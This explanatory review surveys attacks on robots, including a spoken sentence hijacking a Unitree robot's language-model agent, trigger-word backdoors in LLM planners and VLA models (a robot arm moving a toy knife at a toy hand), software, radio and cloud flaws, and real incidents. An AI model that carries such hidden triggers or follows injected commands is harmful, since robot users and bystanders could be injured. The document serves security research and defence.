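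*Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk by Qu, Xu and Xiao at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress, describes how one spoken or typed sentence manipulated the language-model agent on a robot and let the researchers run their own programs with full administrator rights. An attacker with those rights no longer needs to manipulate the model.

This attack differs considerably from CHAI, in which the model keeps control of the robot and makes a bad decision. It also began with an instruction, but it corrupted the robot's software. A rule against violent requests might not have helped, because the instruction did not have to mention violence. The more basic mistake was connecting a model that anyone can talk to with functions that can change the whole system.

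The talk lists flaws in Bluetooth, other radio links and Unitree's cloud service separately from the spoken sentence. The attack therefore probably spread to the second robot through a radio flaw, like the Bluetooth one that IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes, rather than through one robot talking to another.

DARKNAVY sells security services and used the mannequin to impress an audience. In December 2025, Qu repeated a takeover in front of a journalist. Qiao (2025) reports in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* that after about a minute the humanoid stopped responding to its controller and rushed at her, swinging its fist. Qiao does not mention speech as the way in. Despite the staging, this is stronger evidence than VicOne's leaflet because the target was a product on sale, running its maker's own software. It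 reaches level 3.

### The knife test and hidden trigger words

In October 2026, news reports described a robot at the IROS robotics conference that attacked a "human" hand with a knife after hearing one word. The original source is *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), a controlled laboratory experiment from Binghamton University. The attack starts before anyone uses the robot.

The target is a language model that turns a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps. In the set-up studied, the large model sits unchanged on a server, and each robot has a small set of adjustable numbers, a "soft prompt", that adapts the model to its work. The attacker either supplies the training data for this soft prompt or has access to its training. They add examples in which a trigger word appears in the request and a harmful plan follows. Training then minimizes the sum of two errors:

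total error = error on normal requests + error on requests with a trigger

The error is small when the model produces the correct plan for a normal request and the attacker's plan for a request with a trigger. These two goals do not conflict, because the trigger distinguishes the two kinds of request. A buyer who tests the robot with normal requests will therefore find little wrong.

Al Nahian and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the training data for seven language models and tested two triggers on each. The triggers made the models produce every harmful step in 97.3% to 100% of cases, while accuracy on normal requests stayed at 99.4% or more. On six simulated household tasks, five poisoned models had average success rates 2 to 7 percentage points higher than their clean versions. But performance on single tasks sometimes changed a lot, and one model's success rate at using a computer fell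 from 96.9% to 61.5%. A tester might notice such a change by comparing the model with a clean copy, but buyers don't normally have one.

An attacker may want several triggers, so that the attack still works if one word is filtered out. With ten triggers chosen by hand, ordinary words in the same position also set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time, which would soon expose the attack. When an optimizer chose the triggers, the rate fell to 2.5%.

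The physical test used a poisoned planner on a robot arm with a wheeled base. The request "serve apple" plus an invented trigger word led the robot to put the apple on a cutting board, pick up a toy knife and move to cut a toy hand. This was a demonstration on one robot, and the paper reports no success rate for it. The attack's near-100% success rate applies to plans written by seven language models. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, mistakenly calls the machine a humanoid and reports that rate "across various robot models".

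The attack also requires access to the training data and, later, to the robot's input to add the trigger. A person who can already give the robot orders may have easier ways to do harm. The backdoor is most useful when the robot would refuse a harmful order, or when the trigger can arrive in text that nobody checks.

### Altered images and poisoned data in VLA models

A person or a program can read the list of steps that a planner outputs and easily detect a harmful one such as "cut hand", but a vision-language-action (VLA) model may not produce a readable plan to inspect.

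Attackers can compute adversarial images for a VLA much as they do for a sign detector, but with the aim of causing a wrong movement instead of a wrong label. Al Nahian and colleagues note that these images, and similar text strings added to instructions, often work for only one input and must be recomputed for the next. A backdoor avoids this because its trigger works regardless of the rest of the input. *BadVLA* (2025) describes its attack as the first backdoor attack on VLA models, and several others followed in 2026.

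Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested how little poisoned data such an attack needs. They used recorded demonstrations to train smolVLA, a small open-source model, to pick up and place objects with a real robot arm. They added three poisoned demonstrations to 320 clean ones, less than 1% of the total. When an instruction contained the trigger word, the arm locked in one position and never completed the task. Without the trigger, it succeeded about half the time, however much poisoned data they had used.

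This normal success rate is low, which helps the attacker because an owner used to failures may not investigate another one. The result is at level 2, and a frozen arm is a fairly mild outcome. But the scenario is realistic because open-source robotics projects share recordings from volunteers, and a user who downloads hundreds of them is unlikely to watch every one.

*SILENTDRIFT* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to be hard to notice even for someone watching the robot. Many VLAs plan a short sequence of movements and carry it out before planning again, so if each of ten movements is 2 millimetres off in the same direction, the gripper ends up 2 centimetres from its target. The attack introduces the error gradually, with no jerk at the start or end, and only while the arm approaches an object. With less than 2% of the training data poisoned, it succeeded in 93.2%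 of cases on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Without the trigger, the model still completed 95.3% of tasks. This is level 1 evidence.

In November 2026, *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* reported trials on a real robot in which an object in the scene triggered the attack. An optimizer chose the object's surface pattern, size and position, and poisoned recordings made up only 1% of the training data. The attack redirected the arm's whole path rather than just stopping the arm. But it trains separate parts of the model on the clean and the poisoned recordings. The attacker must therefore control the training and then get someone to use the finished model, whereas Bühler and Schutera's attacker only has to contribute three recordings.

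Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *TrustVLA* that users cannot audit the process that produced their model. Checking the robot's surroundings for suspicious objects or words would not be enough, because the trigger in *State Backdoor* (2026) is the position of the robot's own arm when it starts a task.

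## Intrusion through software, radio links and cloud services

An attacker who breaks into a robot's software can send commands straight to the motors, watch through the cameras or switch off a safety check. Unlike a hidden trigger word, this attack does not depend on the robot's model reacting to it. Most of the flaws that allow such break-ins are familiar from ordinary computing, such as a missing password or a key that every unit shares.

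### Why a robot's internal network is often open

Willow Garage, a Californian laboratory, developed the Robot Operating System (ROS) for researchers in the late 2000s. It expected robots to run on private networks shared by colleagues, where passwords would mostly have slowed development. ROS 1 therefore required no password, and any computer that could reach the robot's central directory of programs could read and publish on its topics, the channels those programs use to exchange messages.

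ROS 2 programs find each other without a central directory. Each new program announces itself to the local network through DDS, and the programs already running answer with the topics they publish and read. To exchange messages, two programs need a matching topic, data type and domain number. The domain number keeps neighbouring robots from mixing up their messages, but it defaults to 0 and is not secret. A laptop that joins the robot's Wi-Fi can therefore often read the camera images as easily as the robot's own planner can.

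DDS's security features give each program a certificate to prove its identity, a signed list of the topics it may use, and encryption for its messages. ROS 2 supports these features but leaves them off by default, and a developer who wants them has to create keys and permissions for every program on the robot. One setting lets a program start without protection if its keys are missing, so the missing keys can go unnoticed.

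Robots can remain vulnerable even with these features switched on. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo et al., 2026) summarizes research on SROS2, a set of tools that makes the features easier to enable. One group found flaws in its architecture, and another showed that an attacker who steals the stored keys can compromise the control of an autonomous vehicle.

On many wheeled robots that use ROS, the planner publishes speed commands to a motion topic, and the motor controller reads them from there. Suppose a worker steps in front of a warehouse robot and the planner publishes "stop" ten times a second, while an intruder on the network publishes "forward at 1 metre per second" fifty times a second. A simple controller follows the most recent message, so a false message replaces each stop command within 20 milliseconds, or after 10 on average. The stop command is then in force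 for a tenth of the time, and the robot keeps moving at roughly 0.9 metres per second.

A safety scanner wired directly to the brakes would still stop the robot before it hit the worker, whatever commands the intruder published to the motion topic, but many cheaper robots have no such scanner. The intruder could also leave the motion topic alone and publish a false laser scan that shows an empty aisle. The planner would then issue the command to drive on.

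### The Jeep and the factory arm

In 2011, academic researchers broke into a car through its built-in phone link, but they did not name the model. The problem became famous in July 2015, when Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee from a house several miles away while *Wired* journalist Andy Greenberg was driving it on a highway in St. Louis.

Miller and Valasek broke into the car through the mobile-data connection of its entertainment system, where one service accepted commands without a password. The entertainment system could not send messages on the car's CAN bus, but a chip next to it could. The chip did not check the source of its software updates, so they replaced its software with their own. CAN messages carry no proof of who sent them, so the car's other computers acted on the forged ones.

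They switched on the wipers and then disabled the accelerator, so the Jeep slowed to a crawl in highway traffic. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes and the Jeep slid into a ditch. They could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was reversing at low speed. The entertainment systems shared one mobile network, so they could have reached such a car almost anywhere in the United States. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles as a result. The attack counts as a level 3 demonstration because Greenberg had agreed to it, although the drivers around him had not.

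Two years later, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017) examined an ABB factory arm in *An experimental security analysis of an industrial robot controller*. They entered through the network connection of the controller, the cabinet that drives the arm, and exploited weak authentication and memory errors to take full control of it. An attacker would normally have to be inside the plant network first, but some factories connect their robots to the internet for remote maintenance.

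The effects were less obvious than in the Jeep attack. By changing the controller's settings, the team made the arm draw a line about 2 millimetres out of place, an error that could ruin a batch of parts before anyone noticed. They also described how to make the handheld pendant display a false state, so a worker might approach an arm that only appears to be switched off. In 2020, Mayoral-Vilches and others built Akerbeltz, experimental ransomware for arms made by Universal Robots.

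The designers of both the Jeep and the ABB arm put weak protection at the outer edge and trusted everything inside it. Most of the flaws that researchers found in robots in 2025 and 2026 come from similar trust in anyone on the local network, any phone within Bluetooth range or any customer of the maker's cloud service.

### Robots that accept anyone on their network

Ghost Robotics sells the Vision 60, a four-legged robot for difficult terrain. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes three flaws in the robot. The most serious was that the link between the robot and the operator's tablet had neither encryption nor authentication. An attacker could record genuine commands, imitate them and take full control from another computer. The link runs over Wi-Fi or 4G, and INCIBE scored the flaw as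 remotely exploitable.

The other two flaws gave access to the robot's internal network, where ROS 2 ran without authentication. The robot's router assigned an address to any device plugged into it, so a person with a few moments beside the robot could attach a small Wi-Fi access point and connect wirelessly later. The control app also contained encrypted Wi-Fi and administrator credentials, which an attacker could use to log in.

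A second advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), lists three more flaws in a later version of the app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it and operate its stop functions without logging in. An attacker could also join a session unnoticed, or disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control, leaving them unable to stop the robot from the tablet. INCIBE reports no exploitation of any of the six flaws and does not describe the finders' tests, so the evidence that checks are missing is stronger than the evidence for any particular physical effect.

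Olivier Laflamme and a fellow researcher received a Unitree Go2 robot dog in October 2025 and found their first way to take it over two days later. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two routes. A service on the Go2 runs small programs for its owner, such as a sequence of movements. On one firmware version, this service accepted programs over DDS from any computer on the local network and ran them as root, the account with full administrator rights.

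A newer version hid the relevant DDS topics on the standard model, so the pair turned to the phone app. The app stores ready-made blocks of actions in a database on the phone, and they altered that database to make the same service run their code. This requires control over the app's data, which is harder to get than access to the Wi-Fi network. Unitree has since tightened its review of programs that users share through its marketplace, presumably because a tampered program could reach other owners.

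In both tests the researchers tied their code to a button on the handheld controller, so the code stayed on the robot and ran when someone pressed the button. Unitree reproduced both attacks. According to Laflamme, the company will probably leave the DDS route open on the EDU version because that version is sold largely to people who want to program the robot. An open interface makes programming easier, but it also makes intrusion easier.

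LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform from the AI company Hugging Face, has a history much like ROS's. According to the security company SecureLayer7, LeRobot can split its work between two machines, with the robot sending observations to a "policy server" that has a powerful graphics processor and the server sending actions back. The messages used pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data, so loading a message can run a program. The connection had no encryption or authentication.

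Anyone who could reach the server over the network could therefore run code on it. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) lists versions up to 0.5.1 as affected and states that an attacker can target either the server or the software on the robot's side. How close the attacker must be depends on how the server is set up. A laboratory server may accept connections only from inside the building, while a rented server with an open port can be reached from anywhere on the internet.

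The Hacker News (2026) reports that Valentin Lobstein of the security company VulnCheck confirmed the flaw on version 0.4.3. Another company, Resecurity, warned that an attacker could steal passwords and models or sabotage connected robots. The confirmed result is that the software runs an attacker's code. One can reasonably infer that a moving robot could then cause harm, but nobody appears to have tested this, so the evidence is at level 2.

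The programmers had some warning, because the code contained comments that made an automatic checking tool ignore the dangerous lines. Hugging Face had also created a safer file format because of pickle's known risks. Steven Palma, LeRobot's technical lead, said the project had been mainly a tool for research and prototypes, so the security of deployed robots had not been a strong focus.

### Wireless set-up and shared keys

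A new robot needs the password for its owner's Wi-Fi, but most robots have no keyboard. The owner usually types the password into a phone, which sends it to the robot over Bluetooth. This setup is hard to secure because the robot has to accept text from a phone it has never connected to before, and a program with high privileges has to use that text.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), an audit of the Unitree G1 humanoid that shares its short title with the 2026 paper, describes how this step failed. The robot did not check the network name and password before using them, so an attacker could enter text in those fields that the robot would run as a command. This attack, called command injection, gave the attacker root access from anywhere within Bluetooth range.

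Unitree encrypted the Bluetooth messages, but it used the same key on every G1, H1 and R1 humanoid and on its Go2 and B2 robot dogs. The 128-bit key is practically impossible to guess, but an attacker can extract it from one robot and use it on all the others. If extracting a key takes a week, attacking 100 robots takes one week of work instead of the 100 weeks it would take if each robot had its own key.

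A shared key could also let the attack spread by itself. Makris and Finisterre, who found the flaw, warned that an infected robot could search for others within Bluetooth range and take them over, as IEEE RAS reports. There is level 3 evidence for the takeover of a single robot, but the spread was a plausible prediction from the design. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), Ecovacs vacuums and lawnmowers had a similar weakness because they used one fixed key for their Bluetooth messages.

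An attacker on the G1's local network could spy without root access. The robot's programs exchanged sound, video and LiDAR data over DDS without encryption, so another computer on that part of the network could read it. The audit also calls the G1 a "trojan horse" because it sent data to servers in China every five minutes without telling its operator. This claim needs care because the researchers could not confirm that the robot sent sound or video to the servers. The reports they captured contained battery readings, joint temperatures, the robot's orientation and lists of running services.

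The data volumes also don't quite match. A report of 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds comes to about 0.12 kilobits per second, but the audit gives the main connection's traffic as 1.03 megabits per second, more than 8,000 times as much. Either the robot was also sending something else or the higher figure describes a short burst. The captured session lasted only ten minutes.

The audit rates the G1's security as the most mature its team had seen in a commercial robot, mainly because Unitree encrypted the configuration files. But the outer layer of that encryption used one key for the whole fleet. The audit's industry comparison describes the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, which contradicts its main findings.

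In another test, the team ran CAI, an AI agent for security testing, on the G1's computer. The agent mapped the robot's connections to Unitree's servers and prepared attacks on them. The servers rejected its anonymous logins, and the researchers did not let it use the robot's certificates. The test shows that a hijacked robot can be used to attack other systems without moving.

### Cloud services that do not check ownership

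When a customer opens a robot's app, the cloud service must verify both who the customer is and that the robot belongs to them. Several robot makers neglected the second check.

In August 2026, Laflamme published UniBLEed, two separate attacks on the Unitree G1 EDU. According to Laskov's *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (2026), one starts over an Ethernet cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi access point. The robot's chatbot accepts files of background knowledge but did not check their names properly, so an attacker could place a file in a folder that another service trusted, and that service would run it as root.

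The other attack starts over Bluetooth. The G1 gives a nearby device a key in encrypted form, which only Unitree's cloud can decrypt. This design was better than a single key for all robots, but the cloud decrypted the key for anyone with a free Unitree account, when it should have done so only for the robot's owner, as Paganini (2026) explains in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*.

With the key, an attacker could change the robot's Wi-Fi settings and make it join their own hotspot. A memory error in the Bluetooth software then gave them root access. Exploiting this error was difficult because the robot loads its programs at unpredictable memory addresses. Laflamme used the chatbot flaw to find these addresses, so the demonstration of the Bluetooth attack relied on both flaws.

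Paganini says the result is access to any G1 within Bluetooth range, which may be too broad. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists only the EDU model, with firmware up to version 1.5.2, as affected. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) also treats any effect on other G1 models as unconfirmed.

Laflamme tested the spread from robot to robot on two G1s in one room. One robot did attack the other, which goes further than the 2025 prediction, but the test does not show how quickly the attack would spread through a warehouse. Distance, walls and different firmware versions could all stop it. Laflamme lists possible effects of root access, including listening to people nearby and disabling collision detection on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

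Unitree has since added the missing ownership check to its cloud, which stops the spreading attack as Laflamme demonstrated it. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. The check blocked the usual way to reach the flaws in the robot's own software, even where those flaws remained.

An attacker could exploit the Shark vacuum flaw without such a chain, using the certificate that each vacuum stores to identify itself to the cloud. A researcher known as tokay0 opened a vacuum he had bought, copied its certificate and found that he could use it to send messages through the cloud to other people's vacuums. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) reports that these messages could contain a command, which the receiving vacuum ran as root. An attacker needed physical access to one vacuum,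 which could be their own, and could then attack others from any distance, provided they were in the same region of Amazon's cloud, which the maker, SharkNinja, uses.

With the certificate, tokay0 took over a second vacuum of a different model, also his own, and watched its camera while it drove around. Root access would also have exposed the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. He counted 1,517,605 serial numbers in one region over 24 hours, and 673,816 of the vacuums sent a response suggesting they would run commands. He tried the takeover only on his own vacuums, so these figures are not counts of hijacked devices. But he obtained them by reading traffic from strangers' vacuums, so the flaw had exposed at least some of their data.

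The second vacuum's own certificate did not have these excessive rights, but the vacuum still obeyed commands sent with the first vacuum's certificate. A better password would not have helped, and an owner could protect the vacuum only by disconnecting it from Wi-Fi. Amazon has an automatic check for such excessive rights and rates them as critical.

SharkNinja later said it had completely addressed the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

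DJI's Romo vacuums had much the same problem. A man who wanted to steer his own Romo with a video game controller discovered that the cloud accepted his vacuum's access token for roughly 7,000 vacuums in more than 20 countries, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals (Tom's Hardware gives the number as about 6,700). He could see live video, hear sound and view floor plans, and he did not even have to open the vacuum to get this access.

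### An AI-assisted search of three consumer robots

In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published an audit of a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton for walking and a window-cleaning robot. They used CAI, the agent that had run on the G1, and gave it only the name of each product. It helped them find 38 flaws.

| Robot | Flaws | Access needed | What the team confirmed | What it inferred or did not test |
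|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | Local network for the first mower, then the internet | Root access; shared login details; access to command channels for 267 connected mowers | Taking over all the mowers at once |
| Hypershell X exoskeleton | 12 | Bluetooth range, or the internet for customer data | Connection without authentication; owners' email addresses and usage histories | Reversing the motors; injury to the wearer |
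| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | Bluetooth range, up to about 70 metres according to a component's data sheet | 16 commands, including movement and factory reset; acceptance of unsigned firmware data | Switching off the suction while the robot is on a window |

The Hookii mower combined several of the mistakes described above. A debugging service on the local network gave root access without a password, and the mower's storage contained login details that were the same on every unit. Those details gave access to the server that sends commands to all the mowers, and that server still had its default administrator password. The mower also sent its GPS position every 30 seconds without encryption. It had its own mobile-data connection, so securing the home Wi-Fi would not have closed every route to it.

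Anyone within Bluetooth range could connect to the exoskeleton without authentication. The app's code lists 177 commands, some of which control the motors. The device's identifier was its Bluetooth address reversed, and with it a stranger could look up the owner's email address and walking history in the cloud. The team also found a possible arithmetic error that might reverse the motors, but did not produce a working attack, so the physical danger is less certain than the privacy breach. The same is true of the window cleaner. It could fall on someone if it lost suction on a high window, but the researchers did not try to make it fall.

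The paper argues that AI has removed the need for expertise in hacking robots. CAI needed about 7 hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. These times do not come from a controlled experiment, and a separate human team obtained similar results on the exoskeleton in about 5 hours. The paper describes the discoveries as automated, although human operators guided the tests and stepped in when the tests reached the manufacturers' cloud services. Most of its authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI and sells robot security. The results are good evidence that AI can speed up a specialist's search, but they do not show what a beginner could have done with the same tool.

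The audit also found an outside client in the Hookii server's records. The client had connected through a Slovenian internet provider, stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes of data. The paper does not identify it, and it may have belonged to a distributor, one of the maker's engineers or an intruder.

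## Documented incidents outside the laboratory

An attack on an unwilling target reaches level 4 on the evidence scale, but a level 4 event can still be badly documented. For example, several owners may agree that a stranger took over their robot vacuums, while nobody knows how the stranger got in. It therefore makes sense to grade the evidence that an attack happened separately from the evidence of how it was done.

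### The Ecovacs takeovers

Ecovacs, a Chinese company, is one of the leading makers of robot vacuums. In December 2023, Giese and braelynn presented *Sucking dust and cutting grass* at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg, covering research on Ecovacs robots that had begun in 2018. They asked, among other things, whether someone could use the robots to spy on their owners.

Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke had found two flaws relevant to what followed. The more serious one gave an attacker complete access over Bluetooth from more than 300 feet (about 90 metres) away, according to Android Authority's *Hackers turn robot vacs across the US into obscenity-yelling machines* (2024). The other was that only the phone app checked the four-digit PIN protecting the camera and the remote control, so an attacker who could bypass that check did not need to know the PIN.

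Giese first told Ecovacs about the Bluetooth flaw that same month, and the company initially did not reply, according to TechRadar's *If you think your robot vacuum is watching you*.

On 24 May 2024, an Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuum owned by Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, began to make noises like a broken-up radio signal. Swenson saw in the app that a stranger was using its live camera and remote control. He changed his password and restarted the vacuum, but it soon moved again, and a voice shouted racial slurs through its speaker in front of his family. Swenson switched it off and put it in the garage.

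On the same day, someone used another Deebot X2 to chase a dog around a Los Angeles home and shout abuse. Five days later, a hacker used a third one in El Paso to shout racial slurs at its owners until they unplugged it, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*.

In October 2024, ABC News Australia reported three cases of hacked robot vacuums. Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024) credits ABC with confirming the reports, all of which involved the same model. ABC could not determine how many vacuums the intruders had accessed in total.

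ABC also ran its own test. With the permission of a vacuum's owner, the reporter Julian Fell stood outside his office with a phone and sent the vacuum a small program that Giese had written. The vacuum then downloaded a script from Giese's server and ran it. Fell and Giese could watch through the camera and play a message through the speaker, and the vacuum gave no sign that anyone else was controlling it.

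This test was a level 3 demonstration and probably does not explain the takeovers in May, because an attacker using Bluetooth would have had to be near both Swenson's home in Minnesota and the home in Los Angeles on the same day.

Ecovacs attributed the Minnesota takeover to credential stuffing, according to the OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025). In credential stuffing, attackers take usernames and passwords leaked from one website and automatically try them on others, hoping that people have reused them. The company said it had seen about 90 times the usual number of login attempts, all from one unusual device and location, and had blocked the address. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had obtained passwords by breaking into its own systems.

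This explanation accounts for a remote login but is incomplete. A stolen password should not have been enough to watch through the camera, because the intruder would also have needed the PIN. When Swenson changed the password, that should also have locked the intruder out, unless the system kept accepting a session opened with the old password.

Most plausibly, a reused password let the intruder into the account, as the company said, and the weak PIN check that researchers had warned about then gave access to the camera and the controls. If so, Ecovacs had known about one of the two weaknesses, the PIN check, for about five months. This account is inferred from the known flaws, and ABC did not prove which route the intruders took. There is strong evidence that strangers took over three vacuums, but only moderate evidence of how they did it.

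In August 2024 Ecovacs told TechCrunch that the flaws were extremely rare in normal use and that exploiting them required special tools and physical access to the vacuum. Giese told TechRadar that the Bluetooth attack required only a phone and "the magic payload." After ABC's reports, Ecovacs said it had fixed the PIN problem, but Giese considered the fix insufficient.

The company also asked customers to change their passwords and promised a further update for November 2024. Giese did not blame Ecovacs alone, because the company had paid for a security certification that he said should have revealed several of the flaws. According to CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, the same researchers and Chris Anderson later reported more flaws in the vacuums and their base stations, and Ecovacs released software fixes for them.

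Swenson suspected that the intruder was a teenager jumping from device to device to frighten families. He found out about the takeover only because the intruder made noise. The thought of a quieter intruder worried him more, because the vacuum had been on the same floor as a bathroom his children used.

### Robotaxis that stop for cones and people

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco began disabling driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Cuthbertson explains in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that the software treats the cone as an active construction hazard that the car cannot pass. The car cannot steer around the cone, as it often could on the road, because the cone moves with it.

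A man in Denver has been trapping Waymo cars with traffic cones since the company opened its service there in September 2026. He also throws eggs at the cars, sometimes from inside his own, according to a police report quoted in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026). He pulls his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo to stop it, then places cones around it so that it cannot leave. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports that police had attributed about 30 such attacks to him by 3 December.

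Waymo sought charges in seven of the cases, but the district attorney's office declined to file any because it saw no damage and therefore no crime. Prosecutors have since begun to collect evidence of possible damage. Cuthbertson reports cleaning costs of $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, which would come to at least $24,000 for 30 cars, while Tangermann gives about $2,000 for all the incidents together.

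A traffic cone can stop an autonomous car without any hacking, because the car's software works as its designers intended. The cameras record a real cone, the perception software labels it correctly, and the planner applies a sensible rule about roadworks. The attack's entry point is the space around the car and its effect is that the car stops, but it corrupts nothing, so the cone is not an adversarial example.

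Using a traffic cone to stop a Waymo car is hard to prevent. Waymo could program its cars to ignore a cone that seems out of place, but then a car might drive into a trench that a worker had marked with a single cone. A human driver can get out and remove the cone, or at least recognise that the attacker is not a road worker.

People can also stop a robotaxi with their own bodies, which is more dangerous when someone is inside. At about 3.30 a.m. on 9 May 2026, a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson was waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco's Marina District when a man grabbed the front bumper, which kept the car from moving. He and a second man then took turns hitting the windscreen with a bat-like object, according to World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*, which retells a report in the *San Francisco Chronicle*.

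A remote assistant noticed the car was not moving and decided to call the police. Watson asked over the intercom whether the company could drive the car away, but the assistant refused because the men were blocking it. Watson called the emergency number himself and thought he was going to die. A human driver might have reversed or pushed slowly forward. If a car never moves towards a person, attackers can reliably hold it in place by blocking it, and robbers could use the same method.

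Other attacks on Waymo cars had less to do with autonomy. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco surrounded an empty Waymo and set it on fire by throwing a firework inside. People burned several more in Los Angeles during the unrest of June 2025, and vandals have slashed tyres and sprayed graffiti on others. Vandals can do most of this to any parked car, but a driverless car is easier to surround and has nobody inside to intervene.

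The evidence for these robotaxi incidents is strong, and the method is unusually clear. Waymo has records of the Denver attacks, the police have written a report, and bystanders can see how the attacks work.

### Drones and satellite signals in war

The largest number of robots and vehicles attacked without their operators' consent is probably in Ukraine, where both sides jam and spoof satellite signals and radio links. In May 2023, the British defence institute RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to Russian electronic warfare.

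Many of these drones are only partly robots in the sense used here. A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching its camera feed, and a jammer cuts the radio link without misleading any autonomous function. Drones that fly to stored coordinates are a better example of autonomous robots. The Russian version of the Iranian Shahed navigates to its target using satellite positioning and inertial sensors, so a defender who forges satellite signals can divert it.

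One night in November 2024, Ukraine's air force counted 188 Russian drones and lost track of about half of them, probably because of electronic warfare. Several more flew into Belarus, a Russian ally. These figures come from one side in the war, and a drone that disappears from radar may also have crashed or been a cheap decoy that ran out of fuel. There is strong evidence that interference diverts drones on a large scale, but usually only weak evidence that it diverted any particular drone.

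The most famous case, which is still disputed, dates from December 2011, when Iran displayed a nearly intact American RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret reconnaissance drone. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had first jammed the drone's communications, which made it switch to autopilot. They had then sent it false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran while its computer calculated its position as its home base in Afghanistan. He attributed the damage to its underside to a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two places. US officials said the drone had malfunctioned.

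The Iranian account is possible in principle. In June 2012, Todd Humphreys's group, which later misled the yacht in the Mediterranean, used false GPS signals to take control of a small civilian helicopter drone in an authorised test. But military receivers can use encrypted signals that an outsider cannot forge. Iran would have had to jam those signals, rely on the drone to accept civilian ones, and get past any check against the inertial sensors.

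The drone's condition does not settle whether it was spoofed, because a light aircraft that loses its link and glides down could also land with a damaged underside. Iran certainly had the drone, but the evidence for spoofing is weak, since it rests mainly on one unnamed engineer whose government wanted to look capable.

### The Wuhan stoppage

Late on 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's driverless service, Apollo Go, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (Reuters) reports that police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said nobody was injured. The cause was still under investigation. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step into heavy traffic, and local media reported that people sat in the cars for nearly two hours.

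Speculation followed quickly, because an attacker who wanted to paralyse a city's robotaxis would aim for much the same result. Cybersecurity Italia suggested that a faulty software or map update might have put all the cars into a safe state at once, that an unusual road situation might have sent the decision software into a loop, or that someone might have jammed the mobile network or flooded the servers with traffic. The article cited the anger of Wuhan's taxi drivers, who fear for their jobs, to support the idea of deliberate interference. That is a possible motive, but the article gives no evidence that anyone acted on it.

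In July 2026, 凤凰网科技's column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* attributed the stoppage more specifically to a loss of contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" response that stopped the cars where they were. Several human drivers could not avoid the cars ahead in time and crashed into them. A hundred days later, most of the robotaxis were still under covers in remote car parks.

A lost connection could result from an attack such as jamming, but jamming is unlikely here. The cars stood on several major roads, including two of the city's ring roads, and a jammer strong enough to reach them all would probably have disrupted phones too. Passengers phoned the police from inside the cars. An attack on Baidu's servers would fit better with working phones, but so would a faulty update or a broken network component.

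Large fleets also stop without any attacker. Reuters notes that a power cut in San Francisco at the end of 2025 stranded Waymo cars and blocked traffic. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that San Francisco's mayor contacted the state in July 2026 about Waymo cars that had worsened Independence Day traffic. The Wuhan stoppage should therefore count as a failure unless someone produces evidence of an intruder. It matters for security because losing one connection was enough to stop about 100 cars, and an attacker could learn from that.

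### A hospital robot without a source

The most serious claim in the literature appears in *Security Vulnerabilities and Threats in Robotic Systems*, a review by Abed, Al-Doori and colleagues (2023). According to its abstract, a healthcare robot was hacked in 2022 and gave several patients the wrong medication, which led to severe complications and deaths.

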